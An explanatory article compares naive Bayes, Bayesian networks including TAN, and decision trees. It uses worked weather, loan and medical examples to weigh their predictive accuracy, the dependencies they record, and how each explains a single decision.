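# Accuracy and interpretability in Bayesian classifiers and decision trees

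## The two kinds of classifier and the two things asked of them

Bayesian classifiers and decision trees are two families of computer models that sort cases into categories. A bank might use either one to judge whether a loan applicant will repay, and a hospital might use either to suggest a disease from a list of symptoms. A Bayesian classifier uses probabilities, weighing how common each recorded property is within each category. A decision tree applies a series of questions until the answers settle the category. The simplest Bayesian classifier goes back at least to 1961, and programs that grow decision trees to 1966. Both have stayed in use partly because people can see how they reach their answers, so anyone choosing between them tends to ask how often the model is right and how well a person can understand it.

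### Cases, classes and test data

A *classifier* is a function that takes the description of a case and returns a category, called the *class*. The description is a list of *attributes*, which are recorded properties of the case. For a loan applicant, the attributes might include income and age, and the class might be default or repay. A learning program builds the classifier from *training data*, a set of past cases whose classes are known.

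A program could classify its training cases correctly just by storing them, so researchers hold back some of the known cases as *test data*. *Accuracy* is the share of new cases that the classifier puts in the right class. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) describes an early tree-growing program called ID3 and reports a test of this kind on chess endgames. The data held 715 distinct positions with 49 yes-or-no attributes each. Trees grown from a random fifth of the positions classified over 84% of the rest correctly. A classifier that always named the more common class would have scored about 65%, since 65% of the positions belonged to that class.

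A model can also *overfit*, which means it fits its training data too closely. Records contain errors and coincidences, and a model that is flexible enough will fit those along with the real pattern, so it scores higher on the training data but lower on new cases. Both Bayesian classifiers and decision trees are prone to this.

### Naive Bayes

Quinlan's paper contains a toy data set that can illustrate both families of classifier. It records four weather attributes for each of fourteen Saturday mornings, along with a class that indicates whether the morning suits some unspecified activity. Nine of the mornings are suitable and five are not. The table below counts them by attribute.

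| Attribute | Value | Suitable mornings (of 9) | Unsuitable mornings (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook | sunny | 2 | 3 |
| | overcast | 4 | 0 |
| | rain | 3 | 2 |
| Temperature | hot | 2 | 2 |
| | mild | 4 | 2 |
| | cool | 3 | 1 |
| Humidity | high | 3 | 4 |
| | normal | 6 | 1 |
| Windy | yes | 3 | 3 |
| | no | 6 | 2 |

The counts show how often a suitable morning is sunny. What the user wants is the reverse, how likely a sunny morning is to be suitable. Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

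P(class | attributes) = P(class) × P(attributes | class) / P(attributes)

The upright bar means "given". P(class) is the *prior*, the share of examples in that class before considering their attributes, which is 9/14 for suitable here. The denominator is the same for every class, so only the numerator affects the choice.

The hard term is P(attributes | class). Four weather attributes allow 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 different kinds of morning, and fourteen records cannot fill 36 cells for each class. Twenty yes-or-no attributes would allow more than a million combinations. Naive Bayes gets round this by assuming *conditional independence*: once the class is known, learning one attribute says nothing further about any other. In symbols, A is independent of B given C when P(A | B, C) = P(A | C). The hard term then breaks up into a product of easy ones:

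P(c | a₁, …, aₙ) = α × P(c) × P(a₁ | c) × … × P(aₙ | c)

where α is whatever constant makes the probabilities of the classes add up to one.

Take a morning that is sunny, cool, humid and windy. For "suitable" the product is 9/14 × 2/9 × 3/9 × 3/9 × 3/9, or about 0.0053. For "unsuitable" it is 5/14 × 3/5 × 1/5 × 4/5 × 3/5, or about 0.0206. Scaled to add up to one, that makes the morning unsuitable with a probability of roughly 80%. The table, plus the two class totals, is the entire classifier. (One wrinkle: no unsuitable morning was overcast, so a single overcast sky would multiply the case for "unsuitable" by zero, whatever the other attributes. Programs usually avoid this by adding a few imaginary cases to the counts.)

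Naive Bayes assumes that attributes are independent within each class, which is usually false. *Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt, 1997) gives the example of loan risk, where age, education and income are clearly correlated. Naive Bayes ignores this correlation, so it may count an applicant's degree and high salary as separate evidence when they largely reflect the same fact. Friedman and colleagues still describe naive Bayes as competitive with the leading decision-tree program of the time, which they find somewhat surprising.

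### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network replaces the sweeping assumption with a statement of which variables depend on which. It has two parts. The first is a graph with one node per variable and arrows between nodes, drawn so that no chain of arrows leads back to where it started. An arrow from X to Y makes X a *parent* of Y. The second part is a set of probability tables, one per variable, which give the chances of each value for every combination of its parents' values. The graph has an exact meaning: given its parents, a variable is independent of every other variable that does not lie downstream of it. It follows that the probability of any full description of a case is a product with one factor per variable:

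P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Heckerman (1996), in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, builds a small one for credit-card fraud. Its five variables are Fraud (whether the current purchase is fraudulent), Gas and Jewelry (whether the card paid for either in the last 24 hours), and the Age and Sex of the card holder. Fraud has an arrow to Gas and another to Jewelry. Age and Sex each have an arrow to Jewelry. The product is therefore

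P(F, A, S, G, J) = P(F) × P(A) × P(S) × P(G | F) × P(J | F, A, S)

If age comes in three bands and the other variables have two values each, a table of every combination would need 47 separate numbers, while the network needs 18. To classify a purchase, a program enters the four known values, computes the product once for fraud and once for no fraud, and compares the two. P(A) and P(S) are the same in both products, so they cancel.

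Much of the information is in the missing arrows. No arrow joins Age to Gas, which means the network assumes that the card holder's age has no bearing on recent fuel purchases. No arrow joins Age to Fraud either, so age alone is not evidence of fraud. It becomes evidence once the jewelry record is known, because buying jewelry is more common among some card holders than others.

That is why the set of variables that matter for predicting the class, its *Markov blanket*, consists of the parents of the class, its children, and the other parents of its children. Once these are known, everything else in the network is irrelevant to the prediction. For Fraud, the blanket contains all four other variables. It would exclude a sixth variable that depended only on Age, such as whether the holder is retired, because that variable would add nothing once the holder's age was known. Blankets can be small.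 In a network that Friedman and colleagues learned from a soybean data set with 35 attributes, the class prediction relied on only five of them, and the network classified substantially worse than naive Bayes, which always uses every attribute.

Heckerman's arrows run from cause to effect, but the definition of a Bayesian network does not require this. One way to build a network is to put the variables in some order and decide which earlier variables each one depends on. Heckerman gets the simple graph above by starting with Fraud, whereas starting with Jewelry and ending with Fraud joins every variable to every other. The second graph can represent the same probabilities, but it is nearly useless as a picture of the problem.

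An expert can draw the graph by hand, or a program can search for one that fits the data. A search based on fit alone favors a graph that connects every variable to every other. Such a network matches the training data perfectly but predicts new cases poorly. Friedman and colleagues therefore use a scoring rule that penalizes each additional number in the tables.

Naive Bayes is a Bayesian network with an arrow from the class to every attribute and no other arrows. Richer Bayesian network classifiers add arrows between attributes. *Context-Specific Refinements of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2024) orders these classifiers by how many other attributes each attribute may have as parents: none in naive Bayes, at most one in tree-augmented naive Bayes (TAN), and at most k in the general case.

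### How a decision tree grows

A tree-growing program can start from the same table of weather counts. It needs a first question, and ID3 picks the attribute that does most to reduce uncertainty about the class. The measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. For a group of p suitable and n unsuitable mornings it is

entropy = −p/(p+n) × log₂(p/(p+n)) − n/(p+n) × log₂(n/(p+n))

Entropy is measured in bits. It is 0 for a group whose examples all belong to one class and 1 for a group split evenly between two classes. A group with nine examples of one class and five of the other has an entropy of 0.940 bits.

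Suppose the first question is about the outlook. The four overcast mornings are all suitable, so their entropy is 0. Two of the five sunny mornings and three of the five rainy ones are suitable, so each of these groups has an entropy of 0.971 bits. The average over all fourteen mornings is 0.694 bits, which is 0.246 bits less than before the question. This reduction is the *information gain* of outlook. The gain is 0.151 bits for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature, so outlook goes at the top of the tree.

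The program then repeats the procedure inside each branch, using only the mornings that ended up there. The overcast branch needs no further question. Humidity separates the classes perfectly among the sunny mornings, and wind does so among the rainy ones. The finished tree has eight nodes, of which three are questions and five are *leaves*, the end points that assign a class. The tree does not use temperature.

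Each *path* from the top of the tree to a leaf can be read as an if-then rule. For example, if the outlook is sunny and the humidity is high, the morning is unsuitable. The sunny, cool, humid and windy morning from the earlier example follows this path, so the tree classifies it as unsuitable, as naive Bayes did, but uses two attributes instead of four.

The method is *greedy*, meaning that it chooses the best question at each step and never revises that choice. Quinlan concedes that it may overlook better trees. Overlapping attributes are another weakness, because once the tree uses one of them, a near-copy adds little and may never appear. This effect is called variable masking. Janssens, Wets and colleagues, in *Improving performance of multiagent rule-based model for activity pattern decisions*, mention a belief that tree structures can be very unstable and sensitive to highly correlated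 predictors, and give it as a reason to ask whether trees are the best choice.

An overfitted tree has extra branches. Quinlan shows this by changing the class of a single overcast morning. The smallest tree that still fits all fourteen records then has twelve nodes, 50% more than before the change, and the extra branches describe only the error. One remedy is to stop growing the tree early. Quinlan's program splits on an attribute only if a statistical test rejects, with about 99% confidence, the hypothesis that the attribute is unrelated to the class. The other remedy is *pruning*, which means growing the tree first and then removing branches that are unlikely to help on new cases. With either remedy, some leaves contain a mixture of classes, and such a leaf normally returns the most common one.

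The tree-growing programs C4.5, CART and CHAID appear often in comparisons. C4.5 is Quinlan's successor to ID3, CART measures the mixture of classes with Gini impurity instead of entropy, and CHAID chooses its splits with chi-square tests of association.

### Understanding the model and understanding a decision

People call both Bayesian classifiers and decision trees interpretable. The documentation of *bnclassify*, a software package for learning Bayesian network classifiers, says these classifiers offer competitive performance and "the added benefit of interpretability", and people apply the word to trees almost automatically. Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the term covers several distinct ideas and that authors often claim interpretability without defining it.

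Two senses of interpretability matter for comparing these models. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) distinguishes global interpretability, which is understanding the model as a whole, from local interpretability, which is understanding the reason for one decision. Lipton describes a demanding version of the global sense, *simulatability*, in which a person can take in the entire model at once and work through every step of a prediction by hand in reasonable time.

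A decision tree can be too large to understand as a whole even when each of its decisions is easy to follow. A tree with ten yes-or-no questions on every path has 1,024 leaves, but a reader needs only the ten answers along one path to follow a single decision. Lipton therefore distinguishes the total size of a tree from the length of a path through it, and denies that trees are inherently interpretable. A deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network, even though neural networks are usually the standard example of unreadable models.

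Naive Bayes is harder to categorize. Each of its parts is a simple frequency, but every decision uses all the attributes at once. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) classify decision trees as simulatable and naive Bayes as algorithmically transparent, which in Lipton's scheme means that people understand how the training procedure behaves. This seems harsh for a naive Bayes model with four attributes but about right for one with four hundred.

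Researchers who need a number for interpretability usually count the nodes of a tree, the rules in a list, or the attributes a model uses. A program can do this counting without human readers, and a learning program can keep the count low as it searches. Billa and colleagues, who compared sixteen methods on 216 data sets, used tree size and similar structural measures as stand-ins for interpretability because so much of it depends on subjective human judgment.

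Alex Freitas (2014), in *Comprehensible Classification Models*, explains why size is a poor measure of comprehensibility. It captures only a model's form, so two trees with the same number of nodes get the same score even if only one uses questions that make sense to a doctor. A smaller model also isn't always better for the reader, since an expert may distrust a model that seems too simple for the problem. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014) add that, according to several surveys, such simple measures correspond poorly to how comprehensible people find classification trees.

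Size is even less useful for comparing interpretability across families. The weather tree has eight nodes, while naive Bayes needs thirteen separate numbers for the same data, but a node isn't equivalent to any fixed number of probabilities. Billa and colleagues accept that there is no consistent, objective way to compare interpretability across such different models.

### The claim under test

The common view of the two families makes three assertions:

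1. Bayesian models predict better than decision trees.
2. Bayesian models show how the attributes depend on one another.
3. Decision trees are easier to read.

Attempts to combine the two kinds of classifier rely on at least part of this. For example, *Integrating Bayesian networks and decision trees in a sequential rule-based transportation model* (Janssens, Wets and colleagues, 2006) starts from an earlier finding that Bayesian networks predicted travel behavior better than trees did. The three assertions need to be judged separately, though. The first has to be checked against test data, the second depends on how the models are built, and the third depends on who is reading and whether that person wants to understand the whole model or the reason for one decision.

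Another difficulty is that "Bayesian" covers both naive Bayes and Bayesian networks with arrows between attributes. The second assertion can be true only of these networks, because naive Bayes assumes there are no dependencies between attributes and so cannot show any. A benchmark in which naive Bayes beats C4.5 therefore supports the first assertion for a model to which the second does not apply. Similarly, a network that shows the links between income, age and education in a bank's records is not an argument for naive Bayes.

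## What a Bayesian network records that a decision tree leaves out

A decision tree can predict loan defaults as accurately as the data allow and still record nothing about how borrowers' incomes and education are related. An example with two attributes and a thousand invented applicants shows this.

### One set of loans, three classifiers

Suppose half of all applicants default and half repay. Income is low for 80% of those who default and 40% of those who repay. Education is low for 90% of people with low incomes and 10% of people with high incomes, whether they default or repay. Education is therefore strongly correlated with income, but it adds no information about default once the bank knows an applicant's income. The table shows these proportions for 1,000 applicants.

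| Income | Education | Default | Repay | True probability of default | Naive Bayes estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 360 | 180 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| low | high | 40 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| high | low | 10 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| high | high | 90 | 270 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The classes are evenly split, so a tree-growing program starts with one bit of entropy. Splitting on income gains about 0.125 bits and splitting on education about 0.077, so the program splits on income first. Two thirds of low-income applicants and a quarter of high-income applicants default, whether their education is low or high. Splitting again on education would therefore gain nothing, and the tree stops after one split. It predicts "default" for low incomes and "repay" for high incomes, which is right for 700 of the 1,000 applicants. No classifier that uses only these two attributes can beat 70%, since the tree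 already picks the more likely class in every row.

Education doesn't appear in this tree, although 64% of applicants with low education default, compared with 31% of those with high education. The tree also doesn't record the link between income and education, even indirectly. The program would grow exactly the same tree if education were assigned by coin toss, independently of income.

Naive Bayes uses both attributes and does slightly worse. Education is low for 74% of defaulters and 42% of repayers, so for an applicant with low income and low education it compares 0.8 × 0.74 with 0.4 × 0.42 and estimates a 0.78 probability of default. The true figure is 0.67. Low education mostly repeats the information in low income, but naive Bayes counts it as independent evidence. The overestimate doesn't change the decision for these applicants, because "default" is the better guess anyway. But the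 same double counting leads to the wrong decision for applicants with low income and high education. Naive Bayes compares 0.8 × 0.26 with 0.4 × 0.58 and predicts "repay", although two thirds of them default, which lowers accuracy to 68%.

Adding an arrow from income to education corrects the error. The table for education now has a separate entry for each combination of class and income, and the entries are 0.9 or 0.1 in both classes. For an applicant with both attributes low, the scores for the two classes are 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 and 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9. The 0.9 cancels, which gives the correct probability of 0.67. The other three rows are also correct, and accuracy returns to 70%.

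In this example the network is only as accurate as the tree, but it also records how income and education go together, which helps when a value is missing. Heckerman points out that most models predict badly when one of two correlated inputs is absent, because they do not encode the correlation. If an applicant with low education leaves the income box blank, the network can average over the two possible incomes and put the probability of default at 64%. Without an income, a program using the tree can only fall back on the overall default rate of 50%.

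Heckerman explains the general contrast using medical diagnosis, where the class is an ailment and the attributes are findings. A Bayesian network encodes the links among the findings as well as the links between findings and ailment, while a decision tree encodes only the links to the ailment. Heckerman adds that a tree may still classify more accurately because it has fewer numbers to estimate, and regards the two approaches as identical when the attributes cause the class and no values are missing.

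### How TAN chooses its links

The loan example had one possible link between attributes. Twenty attributes have 190 pairs, and finding the best set of links is computationally intractable if the links are unrestricted. Friedman and colleagues made the problem manageable with tree-augmented naive Bayes (TAN), in which each attribute may have the class and at most one other attribute as parents. Their procedure has five steps.

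1. For each pair of attributes A and B, compute the *conditional mutual information* given the class C, which measures how much B reveals about A when the class is already known:

   I(A; B | C) = Σ P(a, b, c) × log [ P(a, b | c) / ( P(a | c) × P(b | c) ) ]

The conditional mutual information between two attributes, given the class, is a sum over all combinations of their values and the class. It is zero if the two attributes are independent within every class. For income and education in the loan example it is about 0.435 bits, more than three times the mutual information between income and default. The algorithm joins every attribute to every other in a graph and weights each link by its conditional mutual information. It then keeps the *maximum weighted spanning tree*, the set of links with the largest total weight that connects all the attributes without forming a loop. Finally, it picks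 any attribute as the root, points all the links away from it, and adds the class with an arrow to every attribute.

The "tree" in the method's name refers to this set of links, not to a decision tree. After building the links, the program fills in the probability tables by counting.

Friedman and colleagues prove that no other TAN model fits the training data better, in the sense of giving those data a higher probability. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of that probability is the number of cases times the sum of the information that each variable shares with its parents. For an attribute whose parents are the class and one other attribute, this information splits into two parts:

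I(A; B, C) = I(A; C) + I(A; B | C)

The term I(A; C) is the same whichever links the program draws. Only I(A; B | C) depends on the links, and its sum over all of them is the total weight that step 3 maximizes. The computing time grows with the square of the number of attributes and in proportion to the number of cases, so the method is fast even on fairly large data sets.

Friedman and colleagues give the example of a TAN model learned from the "pima" diabetes records, which links glucose and insulin. A glucose reading that is rare within a class may be common among people in that class whose insulin is also unusual. The link keeps the model from lowering the class's probability twice, once for each unlikely reading, as naive Bayes would. However, the program must estimate each probability from fewer cases, because it divides the records by another attribute as well as by class. Friedman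 and colleagues therefore pull each estimate toward the attribute's overall frequency, as if they had seen five extra cases, and TAN in this form was more accurate than naive Bayes in their tests.

The restriction that makes TAN fast also affects how its graph can be interpreted. A spanning tree over n attributes has no loops and always has n − 1 links, however weak some of them are. If age, income and education all depend on one another, TAN keeps the two strongest links and drops the third. So a link in a TAN graph may represent a negligible dependency, and a missing link doesn't mean that two attributes are independent.

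### Variable masking

Education is missing from the loan tree because income masks it. Coadou (2022) warns in *Boosted decision trees*, a guide for particle physicists, that ranking variables by their use in a tree makes a masked variable look irrelevant, even though it would become very relevant if the variable masking it were removed. In the loan example, deleting the income column would put education at the top of the tree, with an accuracy of 66%. Coadou adds that masking does not affect the tree's performance but makes it harder to learn from the tree's structure.

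Masking also makes trees unstable. Janssens and colleagues explain that when two variables are highly correlated, a small change in the sample can shift a split from one to the other. Repeated runs then tend to produce trees with mostly the same variables in a different order.

Suppose the bank in the loan example has records of only fifty applicants. About five of them will have a low income with high education or the reverse. Both attributes give the same prediction for everyone else, so these five determine whether income or education classifies more of the sample correctly. Income gives the right answer for each of the five with probability 0.7, which leaves roughly one chance in six that education comes out ahead. The bank could then end up with a tree that starts with education, and a reader would get a different impression of what matters.

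Sometimes such a switch changes the predictions as well. Cavus (2026), in *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees*, treats the recorded outcomes as one random draw and asks how much a tree's predictions would vary if the same applicants had turned out differently. The variance of a prediction has two parts. *Leaf regret* is the noise in the share of defaults within a fixed leaf, p(1 − p)/n for a leaf with n cases and default probability p. *Structural regret* is the variation that comes from growing a different tree. In a leaf with thirty applicants, two thirds of whom default, leaf regret gives a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. But a tree that splits on income alone gives an applicant with low income and high education a 67% chance of default, while one that splits on education alone gives the same applicant 31%. On several credit-risk data sets, Cavus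 found that structural regret was the main source of variation, and on some it was more than 15 times as large as leaf regret.

Other evidence is less worrying for prediction. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated or a Property* (2026) reports that settings that sharply improved the agreement between trees' predictions left their structures about as varied as before. It concludes that differences in structure need not be fixed, since trees with different structures can still make the same recommendation. Coadou similarly expects the different trees to perform equally well when the training sample is large enough. Accepting these differences seems reasonable if the tree is used only for prediction, but someone who wants it to describe borrowers would get a different description from each structure.

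A larger sample does not fully solve that problem either. *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance* (2020) proves that, when two correlated inputs play symmetrical roles in a simple linear model, two theoretical trees can give the same input very different importance. One tree splits early on the first input and the other on the second, and nothing in the data favors one tree over the other.

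The CART method partly remedies this with *surrogate splits*. For each question in the tree, the program finds the question about another attribute that divides the cases most similarly. In the loan example, the surrogate for income is education, which sends 90% of applicants down the same branch, so the program can use education when income is missing. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) describes how the inventors of CART also used surrogates to measure importance, by crediting each attribute with the reduction in uncertainty that its best surrogate would have achieved at each question. Education would then score 0.077 bits instead of zero. A tree with a list of surrogates therefore keeps some trace of the correlation, but the list is not part of the tree that people normally see, and it covers only the attributes that stand in for a chosen question.

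### How much a learned graph reveals

The loan network above exposes the dependencies among its variables, as people often say Bayesian networks do, but it came from known probabilities. A network that a program has learned from records is harder to read, and the first difficulty is the direction of its arrows.

In the loan example, default and education are independent given income, so the network needs no arrow from default to education and simplifies to the chain default → income → education. The graphs default ← income → education and default ← income ← education encode the same independence. All three can represent exactly the same probabilities, so no number of loan records can distinguish them. *A Transformational Characterization of Equivalent Bayesian Network Structures* (Chickering, 2013) builds on a theorem by Verma and Pearl that two graphs are equivalent if and only if they have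 the same links, ignoring direction, and the same *v-structures*. A v-structure is a pair of arrows that point to the same variable from two variables not linked to each other. The graph default → income ← education has one, and it implies that default and education are independent when income is unknown, which the loan data contradict.

Chickering also proves that equivalent networks need the same number of probabilities and get the same score from several common scoring rules. A search program that uses one of these rules therefore can't choose between equivalent networks by score. Some arrows point the same way in every equivalent network. Chickering calls these *compelled* and the rest *reversible*, and gives an efficient algorithm for finding the compelled ones.

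In a TAN model, every link between attributes is reversible. An attribute's two parents are the class and another attribute, and the class always has an arrow to that other attribute, so there is never a v-structure. The direction of the link between glucose and insulin depends only on which attribute the program took as the root in step 4, so it carries no information about glucose or insulin.

Arbitrary directions can also lead to wrong links. In *Stable Structure Learning with HC-Stable and Tabu-Stable Algorithms*, Kitson and Constantinou (2025) trace a common search method as it learns a small network about lung disease from 10,000 records generated by a known graph. The method adds one arrow at a time. Each of the first two arrows scores equally well in either direction, so the program chooses the direction using the alphabetical order of the columns. It gets the second arrow wrong,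 which causes a later arrow to point the wrong way too, and the program then adds an arrow between lung cancer and tuberculosis that the true graph does not contain. A different column order would have avoided this. Kitson and Constantinou note that column order typically matters more than sample size or the choice of scoring rule.

Their solution is to derive the order from the data. The result then does not depend on how the columns were arranged, unless two columns are effectively duplicates. On networks of categorical variables, one version also produced the most accurate graphs in their comparison. However, a repeatable result can still be wrong, and the program would still have to choose some arrow directions by convention.

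Learned links vary with the sample as well. Friedman, Goldszmidt and Wyner (2013), in *Data Analysis with Bayesian Networks*, used the *bootstrap* to estimate how much. They drew a new data set of the same size from the original records, with repeats allowed, and learned a network from it. After many rounds, the share of networks that contained a given link measured the confidence in that link. They tested the method on data sets of 100 to 1,000 cases generated from three known networks, so they could check the results. Network features with high confidence were rarely false, and most of the errors were true features that the method missed. Results about which variables belong to each other's Markov blankets were more reliable than results about individual links.

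*Heterogeneous Ordinal Structure Learning with Bayesian Nonparametric Complexity Discovery* (2026) reports a graph with twelve links, learned from 4,788 records with eight variables. Five of the links appeared in all twenty bootstrap samples, but the weakest appeared in only three. The finished graph doesn't show this difference, because all twelve links are drawn as plain arrows. Networks therefore share some of the instability for which people criticize trees. TAN can also have a problem similar to masking. If age, income and education are about equally strongly linked, a few different records can change which of the three links it leaves out.

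Even a stable arrow need not run from cause to effect. The loan network has an arrow from default to income because TAN draws an arrow from the class to every attribute, not because defaulting on a loan lowered the applicant's earlier income. Heckerman gives a more general example, in which people who have seen an advertisement are more likely to have bought the product. The advertisement may have caused the purchases, buying the product may have led people to see the advertisement, or something else, such as gender, may have influenced both. The records may also leave out people who neither saw the advertisement nor bought anything, and that selection alone would create a link.

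Observations of these two variables alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Heckerman shows that observing two more variables, income and location, can identify the right explanation if the data show a particular pattern of dependence and independence among all four. This inference assumes the *causal Markov condition*, that a graph of direct causes is also a valid Bayesian network for the data. It also assumes that no independence arises by accident, from causal effects that cancel out. A reader can therefore learn causes from a network, but only by accepting these assumptions and checking which arrows the data require. Neither TAN nor naive Bayes is designed for learning causes.

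### Dependence that holds only in some cases

A decision tree can show that an attribute matters only in some cases, which a plain network graph does not show. In Quinlan's weather tree, humidity matters only on sunny mornings and wind only on rainy ones, and neither matters on overcast mornings. A network could represent the same classifier with arrows from outlook, humidity and wind to the class, but that graph would show only that the class depends on all three. To find out when humidity and wind matter, the reader would have to study a probability table with twelve rows, compared with the tree's five leaves.

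*Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, 2013) uses the term *context-specific independence* for an independence that holds only when some variable has a particular value. A missing arrow, by contrast, stands for an independence that holds whatever values the other variables take. Suppose a loan decision depends on whether the applicant has a guarantor, a low income and a steady job. If income and job make no difference for applicants with a guarantor, the eight rows of the probability table contain at most five different probabilities, but the graph still has all three arrows. In a tree that splits on the guarantor first, the "yes" branch ends immediately, so a reader can see that income and job don't matter there.

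TAN is similarly limited because its links between attributes are the same in every class. Friedman and colleagues also tried *Bayesian multinets*, which have a separate network for each class. With a multinet, a bank could see that two attributes are linked among defaulters but not among those who repay.

But a tree doesn't show every such exception. Boutilier and colleagues prove that if an attribute is absent from every path that fits a given context, it is irrelevant in that context. An attribute can also appear on those paths and still be irrelevant, because the tree tests attributes in an unhelpful order.

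The same problem lies behind *replicated subtrees*, where a tree has to repeat a group of questions in several places. Freitas illustrates them with a small medical tree about age, smoking and a blood test, alongside a set of rules. The tree and the rules do not quite match, as they disagree about old non-smokers with a positive test. A version in which they do match is easy to build. Let a patient be at high risk if he or she is an old smoker, or if the test is positive. That takes two rules, with everyone else at low risk. A tree that starts with age needs the test question twice, once for the young and once for old non-smokers:

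- old, smoker: high risk
- old, non-smoker, positive test: high risk
- old, non-smoker, negative test: low risk
- young, positive test: high risk
- young, negative test: low risk

With a positive test, age and smoking make no difference, but a reader has to compare three paths to notice. Starting with the test would make this obvious and shrink the tree from nine nodes to seven. But if positive tests are rare, a greedy program starts with age or smoking instead, because that gives the larger information gain. If the second rule also had two conditions, say a positive test and a family history of the disease, every tree would have to repeat some questions.

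Trees and graphs are therefore good at showing different things, and a model can use both. Boutilier and colleagues use the network's graph to show the links between variables and store each probability table as a small tree, which makes the exceptions visible too.

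## How each model gives its reason for a single decision

Someone who is refused a loan usually wants to know why, not how the whole model works. The explanation the bank can give depends on the model. A decision tree gives the path the application followed through the tree. Naive Bayes gives a sum of the evidence for and against the decision, and a network with arrows between its attributes gives chains of influence that lead from the known facts to the class.

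### The path through a decision tree

Suppose a bank accepts anyone who has a guarantor or a steady job. A tree for this rule might check for a guarantor first, accept applicants who have one, and check for a steady job only if they don't. An applicant with a steady job but no guarantor is then accepted through the path "no guarantor, steady job". This path is accurate, since the bank accepts everyone who fits that description, but it makes it look as if having no guarantor helped, when the job alone was enough. Checking for the job first would cause the same problem for applicants who have a guarantor but no job.

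In *On Explaining Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020) compare paths with a stricter kind of reason, the PI-explanation. A PI-explanation is a *minimal reason*, meaning a set of the case's attribute values that guarantees the model's decision whatever the other attributes are, but no longer does so if any one value is dropped. A path is *redundant* if it contains conditions beyond a minimal reason. In one of their examples, a tree for deciding when to play tennis has a path that leads to "play" if the day is overcast and humidity is high. The humidity condition is unnecessary because every overcast day leads to "play" in that tree.

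Small trees, such as Quinlan's weather tree, can have no redundant paths. However, the weather tree's paths do not show every minimal reason for a decision. The tree classifies a sunny morning with normal humidity and no wind as suitable, and the path gives "sunny, normal humidity" as the reason. "Normal humidity, no wind" is also a minimal reason, because it guarantees a suitable morning under any outlook, but no path contains it.

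Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that redundancy is unavoidable for the rule "accept if at least one of m conditions holds". It occurs in every tree that classifies all cases correctly, including the smallest one. Whichever condition the tree tests first, it accepts if that condition holds and otherwise goes on to test the rest. The longest accepting path therefore contains m − 1 conditions that fail, followed by one that holds, although the last condition alone is enough to justify accepting.

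Trees learned from real records have the same fault to varying degrees. In the 2020 paper, Izza and colleagues grew trees on 80 public data sets with two programs. On average, 32.1% of the paths were redundant with Interpretable AI, which they limited to six questions per path, and 46.9% with ITI, which had no such limit. With ITI, seven of the eight paths were redundant on one set of heart-disease records, compared with 6% on a letter-recognition task.

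The later paper adds 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and articles, and every one has at least one redundant path. In a medical tree, thirteen of the twenty paths are redundant. Programs that search for the best possible small tree also produce redundant paths. In one such tree, for tic-tac-toe, six of the eight paths are redundant.

Removing the surplus conditions takes little computing time. A program takes each attribute on the path in turn and lets it have any value. If the remaining conditions then allow a path to a different class, the program puts the condition back; otherwise it leaves the condition out. For the Interpretable AI trees, removing surplus conditions took 0.06 seconds per tree on average, while growing a tree took 70 seconds.

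Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations. A path with redundant conditions is still a correct record of how the tree reached its answer, and someone checking the procedure needs all of it. But the results do undermine the idea that a tree explains itself, because a reader cannot tell from the path alone which conditions were necessary. The bank needs a second, fast program to identify them.

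### The sum of evidence in naive Bayes

Naive Bayes has no path to show, since every attribute contributes to every decision. With two classes, however, it is easy to separate the contributions. Dividing the formula for "default" by the formula for "repay" removes the constant α, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log₂ [P(default | a₁, …, aₙ) / P(repay | a₁, …, aₙ)] = log₂ [P(default) / P(repay)] + Σ log₂ [P(aᵢ | default) / P(aᵢ | repay)]

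The left side is the *log-odds* of default. Each attribute adds or subtracts a number of bits, and one bit doubles or halves the odds. If the total is above zero, the classifier predicts default.

In the loan example, half of all applicants default, so the sum for the applicant with low income and low education starts at zero. Low income adds log₂(0.8/0.4), or 1.00 bit, and low education adds log₂(0.74/0.42), or 0.82 bits. The total of 1.82 bits corresponds to the inflated probability of 0.78 from before. The correct total is the 1.00 bit from income alone.

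For this applicant, the bank would only overstate its case, but the explanation is worse for someone with low income and high education. High education contributes −1.16 bits, which outweighs the 1.00 bit from income, so the bank would report that the applicant's schooling had tipped the decision toward "repay", which is accurate about the model's arithmetic but wrong about borrowers.

In *Machine Learning for Medical Diagnosis*, Kononenko gives an example of such a sum for a patient recovering from a hip fracture. The classifier correctly predicted that the patient would have no complications.

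| Attribute value | Bits for (+) or against (−) "no complications" |
|---|---|
| Age 70–80 | +0.07 |
| Female | −0.19 |
| Fully mobile before the injury | +0.04 |
| State of health before the injury: "other" | +0.52 |
| Injured in a simple fall | −0.08 |
| No additional injuries | 0.00 |
| More than 10 days between injury and operation | +0.42 |
| Fracture type Garden III | −0.30 |
| Fracture type Pauwels III | −0.14 |
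| Transfusion | +0.07 |
| Preventive antibiotics | −0.32 |
| Hospital rehabilitation | +0.05 |
| No general complications | 0.00 |
| Examined within 6 hours *and* in hospital for 4 to 5 weeks | +0.21 |
| Joint replacement *and* anticoagulants | +0.63 |

The entries in favor add up to 2.01 bits and those against to 1.03. Kononenko calculates these bits as log₂ [P(class | value) / P(class)], which measures how much a value raises or lowers the probability of the predicted class, not its log-odds. The net 0.98 bits roughly double the starting probability of "no complications". On the same scale, low income in the loan example would count for 0.42 bits instead of 1.00.

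The table is also easy to misread as medical advice. A delay of more than ten days before the operation counts strongly in the patient's favor because such delays went with good recoveries in the records, but that doesn't mean waiting helps.

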